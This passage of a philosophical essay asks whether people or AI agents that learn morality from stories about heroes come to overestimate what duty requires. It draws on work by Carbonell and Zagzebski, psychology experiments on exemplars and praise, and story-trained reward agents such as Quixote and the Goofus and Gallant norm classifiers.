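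The natural objection is that those parents did have the duty, and their ignorance only excuses them from blame. If so, saints can't change our duties, only whether we have an excuse for neglecting them. Carbonell replies that this would still be important, because people who learned about saints could then be blamed for things they couldn't have been blamed for before. That seems right, and if duty and fair blame go together, the two versions are nearly equivalent.

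Carbonell illustrates the effect with someone who gives $100 a year to global health charities. Reading about someone who gives $500 teaches him almost nothing, because he already knows what he could buy with the extra $400. Reading about Farmer might teach him a lot, because he may have assumed that nobody could give up that much without becoming miserable, and Farmer wasn't miserable. Farmer's life may still go well beyond duty, but a life with somewhat less sacrifice might not. Somewhere between giving $100 a year and living in a hut in Haiti, there is an amount the donor can no longer call unreasonable. Carbonell claims that he ought to give more after reading about Farmer, not that he will.

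The argument establishes less than its title suggests. Removing one obstacle to a duty doesn't create the duty, because others may remain. For example, someone might decline to donate a kidney because he reasonably believes that the operation is likely to ruin his health. Reading how rarely donors die from it removes much of that reason, but he still has others, such as the surgery, the recovery and his right to decide what happens to his own body. Records of how often donation goes well are also better evidence of its safety than any saint's example, since a cheerful donor shows only that it can go well.

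For the same reason, Carbonell's argument is hard to extend to the river case, and she explicitly excludes isolated heroic acts from it. The diver mainly took a risk, and her survival is weak evidence of how large that risk was. Her interview would be the same whether nine in ten such swimmers survived or only half.

### Rare temperaments, hidden costs and admiring books

Carbonell's third premise depends on saints being enough like us. She builds this into her definition, but the studies of extraordinary altruists suggest that such people are unusual in some ways. If Farmer could bear his life partly because of a rare temperament, his life is weak evidence of what the $100 donor could bear. Carbonell replies by comparing saints to people who run races of 100 miles or more. Learning about these runners should make us realize that human beings can run that far without permanent injury, so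 we could perhaps run a bit further than we thought, though it shouldn't make us expect to match them.

Farmer's example is better evidence against the belief that *nobody* could live like that than against the belief that *I* couldn't, since I can't infer much about my own abilities from those of an exceptional person. The part of his life that ordinary people can most easily copy is giving money, and they already know more about how that would affect them than about the rest. So his example should have the strongest effect on people who sincerely and reasonably thought that doing any more would ruin their lives, and few people who give $100 a year can be in that position.

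Saints may also give up more than anyone notices at first. Carbonell's later paper *Sacrifices of Self* (2014) describes William Queen, a federal agent who infiltrated the Mongols, a criminal motorcycle club in California, in the late 1990s. He expected danger and long hours, but not how it would affect him to look and act like a criminal all day, unable to take his children to a film. He later regretted the decision. Carbonell also cites a study in which 48 federal police officers practised false identities on a three-week course, and observers saw 66% of them acting in character outside the training. Such sacrifices change the person who would have to assess them, so Carbonell doubts that we can measure them as ordinary losses of well-being.

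Carbonell had warned in her earlier paper that saints may underestimate their losses, and that the joys of such a life don't cancel them. A child who becomes a champion gymnast has still given up a normal childhood. Weigel objects that Carbonell treats the sacrifices of people like nurses as trivial, but this seems unfair, since Carbonell insists that Tom's and Farmer's sacrifices were large. She thinks the two men show that a person can fit such losses into a full life. Queen's case shows that a volunteer can be wrong about this and find out only years later. It also suggests that the effect can reverse, in which case "ratchet" is the wrong word. If people learn that a kind of work does more damage than they had thought, Carbonell's second premise implies that we may no longer be able to demand it of them.

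Most people know Farmer from a book and Tom from a documentary, and writers and film-makers probably prefer people who coped. Somebody who adopted six children, broke down and had to give them up would be just as relevant to what people can bear, but is much less likely to be written about. A flattering account can also make a false belief about sacrifice reasonable. If duty depended only on reasonable beliefs about sacrifice, a biographer could increase his readers' duties by leaving out a breakdown. Carbonell can avoid this by also keeping the simpler limit, so that duty never requires a sacrifice that really is unreasonable.

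Fiction is much worse evidence of what people can bear. A novelist can write a heroine who raises fourteen adopted children and still sleeps eight hours a night. A realistic novel may draw on close observation, but its happy ending isn't evidence that a real person managed. A learner that can't distinguish novels from biographies would therefore greatly overestimate what people can bear, and if it reasoned as Carbonell does, it would demand too much of them.

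### Defining duty by pointing at people

The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski gives exemplars a more basic role. People used the word "gold" correctly for thousands of years before anyone knew its atomic structure, because they meant whatever was the same stuff as *that*. Zagzebski (2010), in *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*, suggests that a good person is likewise a person like *that*, pointing at someone such as Confucius or Francis of Assisi. We pick these people out by admiring them, and can trust our admiration if it survives reflection and criticism. We then find out what makes them good, partly from stories, which she thinks can be as useful here as science was for gold. An agent that learned morality from stories about admirable people would be using something like her method. She leaves aside the difference between fiction and biography.

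In 2010 Zagzebski defined a duty as what an admirable person would feel compelled to do, in the sense that he would feel guilty otherwise. This sets too high a standard in the river case. The diver says that she had no choice and could never have forgiven herself, so by this definition diving in is a duty, apparently for anyone in the same circumstances. Zagzebski leaves some room to avoid this conclusion, because she says that exemplars may have reasons for acting that ordinary people don't have. She also compares a moral theory to a map of the world, which isn't meant to guide anyone through the streets. But we can't tell from the definition which of the diver's reasons are hers alone.

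Zagzebski's 2017 book has a better definition. Birondo (2017), in *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, a review named after the book, quotes it. An act is now a duty if people with practical wisdom would judge it to be the only option, would feel guilty if they didn't do it, *and* would blame others for not doing it. If the diver is such a person, the two definitions give different answers about the man with the rope:

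| What someone leaves undone | Would the diver feel guilty? | Would she blame someone else? | Duty (2010) | Duty (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing the rope | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diving in | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sending the rescued man flowers | No | No | No | No |

She demands the same of herself in the first two rows, so only her attitude to other people shows where the common minimum is. An agent can't learn this by copying her, because the rescue didn't include blaming the man who walked on. It has to infer the minimum from how she reacts to others. Simone Grigoletto draws a similar distinction between making inferences from an exemplar and strictly emulating one, and includes a distortion of duty among the problems with emulating heroes and saints.

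The 2017 definition works only if we point at the right people. Zagzebski's own example of a hero is Leopold Socha, a sewer inspector and former thief who hid Jews in a city's sewers for months in Nazi-occupied Poland, at first only because they paid him. We can admire his courage without thinking that his feelings of guilt define anyone's duties, which may be why Zagzebski appeals to people with practical wisdom rather than to heroes in general. The opposite problem arises with very gentle people. If we pointed at a saint who never blamed anybody, the definition would imply that the walker had no duty to throw the rope. We would need to know whether she thought he had done nothing wrong or was too kind to hold it against him.

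Antigone, by contrast, blames freely. If she is wise, Ismene had a duty to risk execution by helping with the burial. If she isn't, her blame has no bearing on what Ismene owed. It is hard to decide whether Antigone is wise without already having some idea of what Ismene owed, so the definition can't replace our other judgements about duty. Birondo also worries about how the theory would handle cultures that admire different people. But he reports that Zagzebski doesn't think duties exist only because exemplars do. A more modest use of her idea survives these objections, which is to treat a wise person's blame as good evidence of what people owe, even if it isn't what makes them owe it.

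### What one interview can show

Suppose the local paper interviews the diver, and she makes six remarks:

- "I had no choice." This is about her character, or about a duty that she alone had. It is very weak evidence about anyone else's.
- "I'd never have forgiven myself." The same applies, since guilt at one's own omissions is just what heroes have more of than other people.
- "Anyone would have done it." This is a guess about how people behave, and the man who walked on has already shown that it is false.
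- "It was much shallower than it looked." This does bear on common duty, because it suggests that going in was safer for other people too.
- "The man with the rope was marvellous." She doesn't think that he fell short.
- "I can't understand how that other fellow just walked off." This is the best evidence in the interview about the minimum, because she is describing something she would blame anyone for.

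If she had talked only about herself, a reader would have to look at the other people in the story. Birondo complains that Zagzebski says too little about people we find contemptible. They may be more useful than heroes for finding the minimum we owe. If everyone in town despises the walker and nobody criticizes the man with the rope, that suggests where the town thinks duty stops. The town could still be wrong. In a fishing village where everyone is expected to put out in a storm, people might have judged the man with the rope more harshly.

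## What people do when they measure themselves against heroes

People learn from stories too, so if stories alone inflate standards, the effect should appear in people. Someone who judged by the diver's example could make the mistake of thinking that she must dive herself, or of thinking less of the man who threw the rope. Psychologists have run experiments on something close to both mistakes. Most recorded whether people helped or whom they liked, and few asked what people thought anyone *had* to do, which limits what we can conclude.

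### Superheroes in general and Superman in particular

In 2005 the psychologists Leif Nelson and Michael Norton published an experiment called "From Student to Superhero". According to *Superhero Super-Priming*, a Neuroscience Marketing blog post about the work, students listed words related to superheroes, to Superman or to something neutral, or unscrambled phrases containing such words. Nelson and Norton then gave them a chance to volunteer. Students with superheroes in mind volunteered more than the neutral group, and the difference was still visible months later. Thinking about Superman had the opposite effect.

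The usual explanation is that the category "superhero" brings bravery and helpfulness to mind, and the student sees a little of both in herself and acts accordingly, whereas Superman is an individual, so she compares herself with him and falls short. Another idea is that invented heroes inspire people because nobody feels inferior to someone who doesn't exist. That can't explain why thinking about superheroes and thinking about Superman have different effects, since Superman is fictional too.

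If the Superman result is right, it is a small example of Urmson's prediction that people faced with a code that demands heroism would neglect its easy parts as well. But it is a priming result, meaning that a brief reminder of an idea supposedly changes later behaviour, and priming results have a poor record of replication. In the best-known experiment of this kind, students who had unscrambled sentences about old age walked more slowly down a corridor. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated it in 2012, timing the walkers with infrared sensors, and found no slowing except when the experimenters expected it.

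*Heroic helping* (Van Tongeren, Hibbard and colleagues, 2018) gives some support to the idea that superhero images make people more helpful. In the first experiment, 246 people saw scenes with either superhero or neutral images, and the superhero group reported stronger intentions to help. In the second, with 123 people, those who saw a superhero poster helped an experimenter with a tedious task more than those who saw a poster of a bicycle. Neither experiment compared superheroes in general with one particular hero, so the claim that a single towering figure puts people off needs better evidence.

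### Volunteers within reach

The best evidence comes from education research. In *Attainable and Relevant Moral Exemplars Are More Effective than Extraordinary Exemplars*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2017) took five Korean students' accounts of their own volunteering and changed only the number of hours. A student might tutor disadvantaged children for one hour a week in the attainable version and about fifteen in the unattainable version. To decide what counted as attainable, the team had asked 35 other students how much time they could give. On average, these students said they could give about four hours a week without hesitation and about seven and a half at most.

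Fifty-nine undergraduates then read five attainable stories, five unattainable ones, or five ordinary news reports. Six weeks later, 54 of them reported how much volunteering they had done in the past month, and the team checked the organizations they named. Volunteering rose more among readers of the attainable stories than among news readers. The increase among readers of the unattainable stories was not significantly larger than the increase among news readers.

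The paper's title claims a bit more than this. In a direct comparison, the two story groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.17), though a second analysis, of whether people volunteered at all, favoured the attainable stories. With fewer than twenty people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect.

The second experiment was larger and took place in a Seoul middle school. For eight weeks, two classes discussed good people they knew, such as a teacher who volunteered, and two other classes discussed figures like Mother Teresa and Martin Luther King Jr. Of the 111 pupils, 107 completed both surveys. The pupils who had discussed people they knew did more voluntary service afterwards than the others, though they were no keener to do it in future. People they knew were both easier to copy and more like them, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.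 There was also no class without exemplars, so the famous figures may have discouraged pupils, had no effect, or helped less than familiar people did. In a later paper (2022), Han and other colleagues found that university students reported more inspiration after reading about a recent graduate of their own university than about a famous exemplar from decades ago.

These results fit a milder form of Samuel Johnson's worry that readers would despair of imitating perfect people, since the extraordinary exemplars mostly failed to move people. They also bear on Carbonell's ratcheting-up effect. A student who tutors fifteen hours a week might leave readers without an excuse, but Han's readers found that example harder to copy than the one-hour version. This doesn't refute Carbonell, but it suggests that the people who most need their standards raised may not notice when an example raises the standard.

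### Telling the truth like George Washington

Stories about plain duties can work on much younger children. In *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?*, Lee, Talwar and colleagues (2014) tested 268 Canadian children aged three to seven. Each child tried to guess what a toy was from its sound. The experimenter put a new toy behind the child, said not to peek, and left for a minute. Hidden cameras showed that 198 children peeked. The experimenter came back, read a story, and asked whether the child had peeked.

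The legend in which the young George Washington admits to cutting down a cherry tree, and his father praises him for it, made children who had peeked significantly more honest than a control story about a tortoise and a hare did. "Pinocchio", in which the hero's nose grows when he lies, and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which the boy dies because nobody believes him any more, had no significant effect. Children who had peeked and heard the Washington story had about a third of the control group's odds of lying, but the absolute effect was modest, and Lee's team put the fall in lying at about 18%. When they changed the ending for another 60 children, so that George lies and his father takes away his axe, the effect disappeared.

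The experimenter also told the children to "be like George Washington" before asking the question, so the story was not the only influence on their answers. The experiment also measured honesty only a few minutes later. Still, it shows small children taking a protagonist as a model and learning the right minimum standard, because everyone has to own up to what they have done. They resemble the agent that learned to queue and pay at the pharmacy. Nobody has run the corresponding experiment with a story about a child who runs into a burning house, since it could put children in danger.

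### Selfish, fair and generous

The second mistake, thinking less of the man with the rope, is about judging other people. In 2014 the psychologists Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley asked people to judge others who had behaved selfishly, fairly or generously. Ratings fell steeply as people became more selfish but hardly rose as they became more generous than fair, so someone who gave away a great deal got about the same rating as someone who gave a bit more than he had to.

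A rating scale with a maximum could produce this pattern by itself, if people had already rated the fair person near the top. Klein and Epley checked this by having people guess how much the person gave to charity each year, a measure with no upper limit, and got similar results. *It pays to be nice, but not really nice*, by Klein, Grossmann and colleagues, reports a study in which 1,240 people in seven countries judged someone who gave various amounts of money to a stranger. The results suggest that the uneven pattern is not just American.

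The bend in the ratings comes roughly where people think the minimum is, so they would rate the walker far below the diver and the man with the rope nearly as highly as the diver. Similarly, Han's readers rated the fifteen-hour tutors no higher for moral excellence than the one-hour tutors.

When Klein and Epley's participants compared givers side by side, ratings no longer leveled off but kept rising with generosity. The same may happen with stories, which often put the hero next to someone who does less. But rating the diver higher doesn't mean rating the man with the rope lower. To show that heroes inflate the standard, an experiment would have to find that people rate the man with the rope lower alongside the diver than alone, and preferably that they also start to blame him.

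### Resenting the do-gooder

People sometimes dislike a person who behaves better than they do. Benoît Monin and colleagues (2008) studied reactions to moral rebels, people who refuse to go along with something they think is wrong. In one experiment, some participants played detective with evidence that pointed to a Black suspect, while others only watched. Both groups then learned about someone who had refused to accuse the suspect because the task seemed racist. Those who had done the task disliked the rebel, while those who had only watched preferred him to someone who had complied.

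Julia Minson and Monin (2012) studied meat-eaters' opinions of vegetarians. Just under half of their participants associated vegetarians with negative words, and the words were more negative the more the participant expected vegetarians to feel morally superior. In a second study, people rated vegetarians less favourably if they had first imagined what vegetarians thought of them.

Someone who resents a hero may half accept her standard, even while he runs her down. A man who was quite sure that refusing the task was optional would have little reason to mind that somebody refused. But the rebel's act was arguably a duty, and the people who disliked him had just done what he declined to do, which put them in the walker's position. The man with the rope has an answer if he imagines the diver judging him, and we can't tell from the experiments with moral rebels whether he would resent her anyway.

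In experiments by Craig Parks and Asako Stone (2010), participants played a game in which members of a group contributed to a shared resource and then drew on it. One member gave a lot and took little, though no rule required it. Many participants wanted to expel this person, almost as they would a freeloader. Some explained that the person made the rest look bad by setting a standard they didn't want, and others thought the person was breaking the group's norms. Those who gave the first reason evidently thought a generous example could turn into a demand, and they tried to keep their own standard unchanged by getting rid of the example.

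### When children learn that some good acts are optional

Adults come to these experiments with a sense of where duty stops, but children still have to learn this, and in that respect they are more like a learning machine.

Children understand obligation early. By about age four, they can distinguish what someone "has" to do from what she "likes" to do and what she "usually" does. Dahl, Gross and Siefert (2020), in *Young children's judgments and reasoning about prosocial acts*, interviewed 52 children aged three to five, the age at which children start to explain their moral judgements. They used four categories for helping: wrong, permissible but better left undone, obligatory, and beyond duty. Their work belongs to the same line of research as Peter Kahn's 1992 interviews with schoolchildren. Dahl and Paulus, in *From Interest to Obligation*, summarize this research as finding that people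 regard saving a life as obligatory in some situations, and in others regard altruism as good but not required.

Small children, though, put a great deal on the obligatory side. Marshall and Wilks (2024), in *Does Distance Matter?*, told American children aged five to nine, and adults, about pairs of strangers. If one needed help and the other could give it, would the other *have* to? They ran the study twice, and estimated these chances that a person would say yes:

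| | Younger children (about 6) | Older children (about 8) | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 37% | 10% | 3% |
| Second study | 59% | 30% | 10% |

The adults' figures are very low, but the question didn't say what the stranger needed, and the experimenters had mentioned donating money as one way to help. Most adults say emphatically that you must wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child. So the table shows a decline with age in a vague case, but it doesn't show that adults think helping with the rope was optional.

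Younger children who said yes mostly gave need as their reason, as in "she might have broken her leg." Older children who said no mostly talked about freedom, and one explained that everybody is "free to say no". Marshall and Wilks doubt that the younger children were just saying yes to everything, because in other studies children of that age say that a stranger who doesn't know about the problem doesn't have to help.

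Children also consider effort and role, which would both help them judge the people at the river. According to Marshall and Wilks, Dahl's group found that the effort involved changes whether children think helping is obligatory. Even toddlers go easier on someone who refuses to help when helping is a burden. In *Young children's moral judgments depend on the social relationship between agents*, Mammen, Köymen and Tomasello gave pairs of four- and six-year-olds stories in which helping a child meant, for example, giving up one's own water. The six-year-olds expected more of a parent than of another child, and more often said of the parent that "she has to help". Understanding this is a step toward understanding why a lifeguard has to go in when the woman on the bank doesn't.

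Children's ideas about who has to help others develop differently in different countries. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study in which five- to ten-year-olds in five countries heard about a child who had fallen or was hungry. The youngest thought that any parent, friend or stranger nearby had to help. In the United States and Germany, older children thought that only parents did. In India and Japan, older children generally still thought that friends and strangers had to help too, and in Uganda they were even more likely to think so than younger children.

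This is a problem for anyone who judges whether a standard is inflated by comparing it with that of American adults. A Ugandan eight-year-old who says a stranger must help a hungry child may be closer to the true minimum than a German eight-year-old who says the stranger needn't. The comparison does show that children raise or lower their idea of the minimum to match the people around them. Marshall and colleagues suggest that adults tell small children simply to help everyone, and that children later learn the exceptions and the burdens of helping. A six-year-old who has mostly heard the simple message is about as close as a human being gets to the story-trained agent in the argument.

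Khan (2023) reports that children and adults also disagree about whether it is morally better to do one's duty or to go beyond it. Across three studies with 796 participants, children agreed that acts beyond duty were not required but thought it better to do one's duty, while adults thought it better to go beyond it. This held even when the same act was described as a duty in one case and as beyond duty in the other. If the finding is right, the good-ought tie-up doesn't come naturally to children, who can see that an act is optional but don't yet think that this makes it better.

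### Praise, blame and what other people do

Adults seem to read praise as a sign that an act was optional. Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro (2024), in *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required*, first asked 150 Americans to name one act that was a duty and one that went beyond duty, and to rate both from 1 to 7:

| Average rating | Duty | Beyond duty |
|---|---|---|
| How likely they would be to do it | 6.52 | 5.11 |
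| How much people should do it | 6.35 | 5.26 |
| Praise deserved for doing it | 3.84 | 5.53 |
| Blame deserved for not doing it | 4.81 | 3.26 |

On this scale 1 meant no blame at all, so on average people assigned some blame for omitting acts they had just described as beyond duty. They may have been applying an inflated standard. It may equally be that some participants were thinking of small favours, which we do blame people slightly for not doing, or that participants were reluctant to use the end of the scale. They also gave acts beyond duty a high "should" rating, which supports Heyd's point that "ought" can recommend as well as require.

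In four further experiments, Anderson and colleagues instead had participants infer norms from praise. One, with 1,202 participants, was set in an imaginary foreign country whose norms they couldn't know. Participants took praise as evidence that an act was less common there, less expected and less required. They also thought people would be less likely to do it, although participants in another of the studies had predicted that praising someone would make him repeat what he did.

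So a listener who hears about the diver's medal should conclude that nobody had to dive. Hearing about heroes seems mostly not to change the standard adults apply to other people. It sometimes gets people to do a little more themselves, when the example is one they could follow, and it sometimes makes them defensive. But none of the researchers told one group about the diver and another group nothing, and then asked both whether the man with the rope did wrong, so the conclusion about standards is an inference from related results.

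Praise can also set the standard too low. If the town praises the man for throwing the rope as warmly as it praises the woman for diving, a newcomer may decide that throwing the rope was optional too. Children get particularly mixed signals, because adults praise them for owning up and sharing as well as for real generosity.

Blame is a better guide than praise to what people think others should do. In Anderson's first study, the more people thought others should do something, the more they would blame them for not doing it, while praise was hardly related. Children learn a good deal about the minimum expected of them from who gets told off, and more from which excuses are accepted. "I can't swim" excuses the man on the bank for not diving in, but it doesn't excuse the walker, who only had to pick up a rope. Whether an AI system receives such cues depends on what it learns from.

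Children also see what most people do, which in public fights and arguments is usually something modest and useful. This is the weakest cue, because common behaviour can be bad. A child in a town where everyone walks past fights would learn that walking past is normal, and wouldn't learn that it was wrong until somebody got angry about it.

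## How an agent draws a standard from stories

The first AI systems to learn right conduct from stories had much less to go on than a child does. They received sentences about what characters did, sometimes with a label attached, whereas a child also learns from other people's anger. Developers now use large language models, but the older systems are simple enough that we can see where a standard comes from.

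The first program was Quixote, which Riedl named after Cervantes' hero, who reads about chivalrous knights and decides to behave like them (Flood 2016, *Robots could learn human values by reading stories, research suggests*). In the novel, Don Quixote finds a farmer whipping a boy called Andrés, makes the farmer promise to stop, and rides off delighted. The farmer then whips Andrés harder than before, and when the boy next meets Don Quixote, he begs him never to help him again. Don Quixote took the rescues in his books as his own duty, as in (4a), and harmed the person he meant to save, though the program never faced a situation this dramatic.

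### From stories to reward

Quixote turns stories into behaviour in five steps:

1. People write short stories about one situation. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, used 60 stories about a bank robbery by paid online workers, who had to write simple sentences with one verb each.
2. Software groups sentences with similar meanings into events and discards any that fit no group.
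3. It compares the stories to work out which events come before others and which never occur together. The result is a plot graph, a sort of flow chart of what can happen.
4. It unfolds the graph into a tree in which each path is one complete story. The tree keeps track of how far the agent has got. Without it, an agent could earn endless reward by walking in and out of the same door.
5. It matches events to the actions available in a simulated world, and gives reward for each action that moves the story along. The agent then learns by trial and error, over hundreds of thousands of attempts, which sequence of actions earns the most.

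Harrison and Riedl treat the collection of stories as defining a space of acceptable behaviour. The agent may take any route through that space and doesn't have to reproduce every story. In principle, then, a story in which someone throws a rope and one in which someone dives in could both count as acceptable.

A hand-drawn plot graph generated the 213 stories for the pharmacy experiment. The trained agent got a prescription, withdrew money, paid for the medicine and went home. A medical examination failed a quarter of the time, and if the agent couldn't get a prescription at either the clinic or the doctor's office, it bought a weaker drug rather than stealing. In a separate paper, *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl showed people replays of this Quixote agent next to one that earned reward only for getting home with the drugs. Viewers thought the Quixote agent more humanlike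 in 74 of 108 comparisons and the other agent in 20, and saw no difference in 14. Behavior can be humanlike without being right, but for queueing and paying the two more or less coincide.

The robbery is a stranger case, because the lead character, John, is the robber. Georgia Tech had announced that Quixote would earn reward for acting like the protagonist, but in the robbery experiment the agent controlled every character and earned up to 2 points whenever any of them advanced the plot. Harrison and Riedl wanted believable characters for video games, so this was reasonable. But in their sample story, the police catch John and he is convicted, which most readers would take as a judgement on what he did. The agent earned points for the arrest just as it did for other plot events. When Harrison and Riedl set a strict rule for matching events to actions, the software found no match for the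 police, and the robbery took place without them.

Riedl told Science Friday that a computer should in theory be able to learn from the bad ends of antagonists that some behaviour has bad results, but Quixote as built could not do this. Premise (2), that the agent takes protagonists as its model of right conduct, was true of Quixote only when the people supplying the stories picked a well-behaved protagonist.

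### Typical stories and remarkable ones

The errand and robbery stories contained no heroism, so Quixote could not have learned an inflated standard of it from them. Riedl described the early stories as childlike procedures, such as John walking to the bank and standing in line. He also noticed that people tend to say what *should* happen even when telling stories this simple.

This probably has a lot to do with how researchers collected the stories. They asked workers to describe how they thought a bank robbery would go, which brings out what is typical. Riedl noted that people often tell stories about the unexpected when they choose what to tell. His long-term plan was to give a computer the films, television and books of a whole culture, which would have replaced stories about the typical with stories about the unexpected.

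He expected the sheer number of stories to help, because machine learning picks up whatever is most common. Quixote's reward works roughly this way, since an event earns more if more of the stories contain it. But rescue stories are mostly about rescuers. Suppose that in 100 river stories, 90 heroes dive in and 10 throw a rope. With the base reward of 10 from the pharmacy experiment, diving earns 9, throwing the rope earns 1, and walking on loses 1. Throwing the rope earns a reward only because some heroes do it, and an agent that maximizes reward still dives every time.

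The plot graph can mark events as optional, meaning that a story is complete without them. Suppose a third of the pharmacy stories mention holding the door for the next customer. The graph would mark this as optional, but the reward for it would be about 3.3, more than the agent loses by taking an extra step. The trained agent would always hold the door, because the reward doesn't reflect that customers may skip it.

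A step the graph marks as optional isn't necessarily beyond duty. Storytellers leave out steps that seem obvious, so the graph could mark paying as optional just because several authors didn't mention it.

Vice's *AI Can Learn Values From Reading* quotes a caveat from the original Quixote paper that, even for an agent with a reward learned from stories, it is possible that "extreme circumstances will result in psychotic-appearing behavior". In an extreme circumstance such as a drowning, stories about errands would give the agent little help, and stories about heroes would mislead it if its owner, who can't swim, asked what he should do.

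### The good boy in the comic

Three years later, Riedl, Harrison and two colleagues tried to build a program that could tell good behaviour from bad in any description, rather than a reward for one situation. They took their examples from *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that began in 1940 and has long appeared in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. It shows two boys in the same everyday situation, where Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does.

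In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took 1,387 sentences from Goofus and Gallant strips published between 1995 and 2017. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns, labelled Gallant's actions normative and Goofus's non-normative, and trained several programs on half of the sentences. The best one, built on Google's language model BERT, labelled 90.8% of the other half correctly. Twenty people who tried the same task got 81.8%.

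Gallant is not a hero. In a typical sentence, he might finish his chores before playing. Most children could do as well on a good day, and nobody could learn from him that people have to risk their lives. His strip is also a better source for a standard than a rescue story, because Goofus shows the kinds of things children get told off for.

The comic strip Goofus and Gallant has only two boys, and no panel shows a child who plays first and does his chores after supper, though he has probably done nothing wrong. The program has to put him with Gallant or with Goofus. If it puts him with Goofus, it treats a good habit as a duty, which inflates the standard slightly even though no heroism is involved.

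The two labels fit heroes even less well. Frazier and colleagues also tested the program on science fiction summaries and on events from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of plots for writers. They asked people to label the events and to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in context. Someone who applied this literally to the river example would have to label the dive non-normative, the same as walking on. Someone who took the labels to mean good and bad would give the dive the same label as throwing the rope. Either way, the label would hide an important difference between the dive and the other act.

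With no further training, the best programs labelled 74% of the *Plotto* events and 73% of the science fiction events correctly. With some labelled examples from the new material, these figures rose to 84% and 87%. A program that gave every *Plotto* event the same label would have matched the 74%, because the precision and recall that Frazier and colleagues report imply that about three-quarters of the events shared one label. Their program had still learned something, because it did better on a measure that corrects for uneven labels, but Gallant's manners seem to be only a modest guide to judging events in melodrama.

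### From the comic to agents

The group then used the program to train agents that act. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues gave agents one reward for doing their task and another for doing things the program classed as normative. Their example is a post office robot that earns reward for stamping forms but could also help customers, which isn't part of its job.

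The idea was tested in three small text-based worlds. In one, the agent plays a superhero who has to stop a bank robbery. It can beat up an informant and shoot the robber, or do the informant a favour and persuade the robber to surrender, which takes longer. Adding the normative score to the task reward was hard to tune, since one tended to outweigh the other. Training the agent on the task and using the normative score to re-rank its options at each step worked better. Agents with this guidance took more normative and altruistic actions than agents that only pursued the task.

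Scoring the job separately from other conduct is useful, but the normative score still combines what the robot owes customers with what would merely be kind. In the post office, the robot would raise that score both by not insulting a customer and by carrying her parcel to the car, so neither score distinguishes required acts from optional ones.

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2022) criticized their own two-way labels in *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories*, pointing out that norms rarely divide neatly into positive and negative. They had people describe the principle behind each comic and sorted the answers into 13 groups, such as politeness, cleanliness and caution. Their better model picked the right principle for 32% of new examples, while people doing a similar task got 14% and guessing would get about 8%. The principles also don't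 separate duties from ideals. The examples the team gave its workers included both "Don't steal" and "Stand up to bullies", though a frightened eight-year-old may have no duty to stand up to bullies.

*Story Shaping*, a later method by Peng, Cui and colleagues, takes imitation further by having an agent reward itself for making its own world resemble the world of an exemplary story. This is sensible for a story about cooking dinner, but if the story is about the diver, anything less than a dive makes the agent's world less like the story, and throwing the rope earns a reward only if she threw one too.

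### Why one reward number is not enough

An agent of this kind chooses by comparing one number for each act, usually the total reward it can expect if it does that act and then behaves as well as possible. An act's regret is how far its number falls below the best act's. With the river rewards of 9, 1 and −1, throwing the rope has a regret of 8 and walking on has a regret of 10.

Most people see a difference in kind between the two men, since they think the man with the rope did enough and the man who left did not. By the numbers, the two differ only in degree, and by a fairly small amount, so the man with the rope seems to have done nearly as badly as the man who left.

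We could try to draw a line at zero and call any act with a positive reward acceptable. With these rewards, the line happens to fall in the right place. But nothing in the training keeps it there. If we subtract 5 from each reward, the agent has to choose between 4, −4 and −6. It makes the same choice as before, but throwing the rope is now below the line. (In a longer task, subtracting a constant can change what the agent does, because it gives the agent a reason to finish quickly. That has nothing to do with duty either.)

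A maximizing agent is therefore built to treat the best act as the one it ought to do, since any lower-scoring act counts as a mistake. This is harmless only when the best act is also required.

The agent could also store, for each act, whether that act falls below the minimum. It could then class throwing the rope as less than the best but still perfectly acceptable. This would prevent (4b), the condemnation of other people, but not (4a), because the agent would still choose the highest reward and so dive every time itself. To make heroism optional for the agent too, its designers would have to let it settle for an act that is good enough.

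Whether an act is required or supererogatory (good, but more than duty requires) can't be a fixed property of the act, because it depends on the alternatives. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a self-driving car in a narrow tunnel. It can kill three pedestrians or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger, and they suppose that people judge that it should swerve. In a slightly wider tunnel, the car could also scrape along the wall, which might injure the passenger and seriously injure one pedestrian. Swerving into the wall is still best on a utilitarian count, but Szabo and Modgil think it is now supererogatory.

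They suggest giving the utilitarian verdict less weight in such a case. This might produce a reasonable decision, but it lowers the score of the sacrifice, which is just as admirable in the wider tunnel as in the narrow one. An agent that gives each act one overall score can stop demanding the sacrifice only by rating it as less good.

### Labels that keep good and required apart

Researchers do not have to judge an act with a single score or two labels. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020) is a collection of about 292,000 everyday social norms, with separate ratings for how good or bad an act is, how many people would agree, and how much cultural pressure people feel to do it or avoid it. The middle of the pressure scale is "discretionary", so an act can be rated both good and discretionary, which is close to the definition of supererogatory.

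Goodness and pressure mostly rise together in the data, but some good acts are discretionary, and some morally neutral acts come with strong pressure, as wearing black to a funeral might. The two ratings differ mainly where people disagree about whether the act is good. Where nearly everyone agrees, pressure follows goodness closely. The river case doesn't fit this pattern, because nearly everyone thinks diving in is good but hardly anyone feels pressure to do it. A collection of everyday norms probably contains few acts like that, so a model trained on it might learn that whatever everyone admires is also expected.

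Delphi, a system that gives moral verdicts on short descriptions of behaviour, learned partly from these norms. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), its answers include "It's good" for confessing, "You shouldn't" for getting too close to a skunk and "It's understandable" for not wanting to be socially awkward. It can also sort acts into three classes: good, bad, and neutral or discretionary. Heroism doesn't belong in the third class, which is for acts that are merely all right, so diving in would presumably count as good, along with throwing the rope.

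If we apply the different labels to the river, they would probably come out like this:

| | *Goofus & Gallant* | Delphi's three classes | *Social Chemistry 101* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diving in | Unclear | Good | Good, discretionary |
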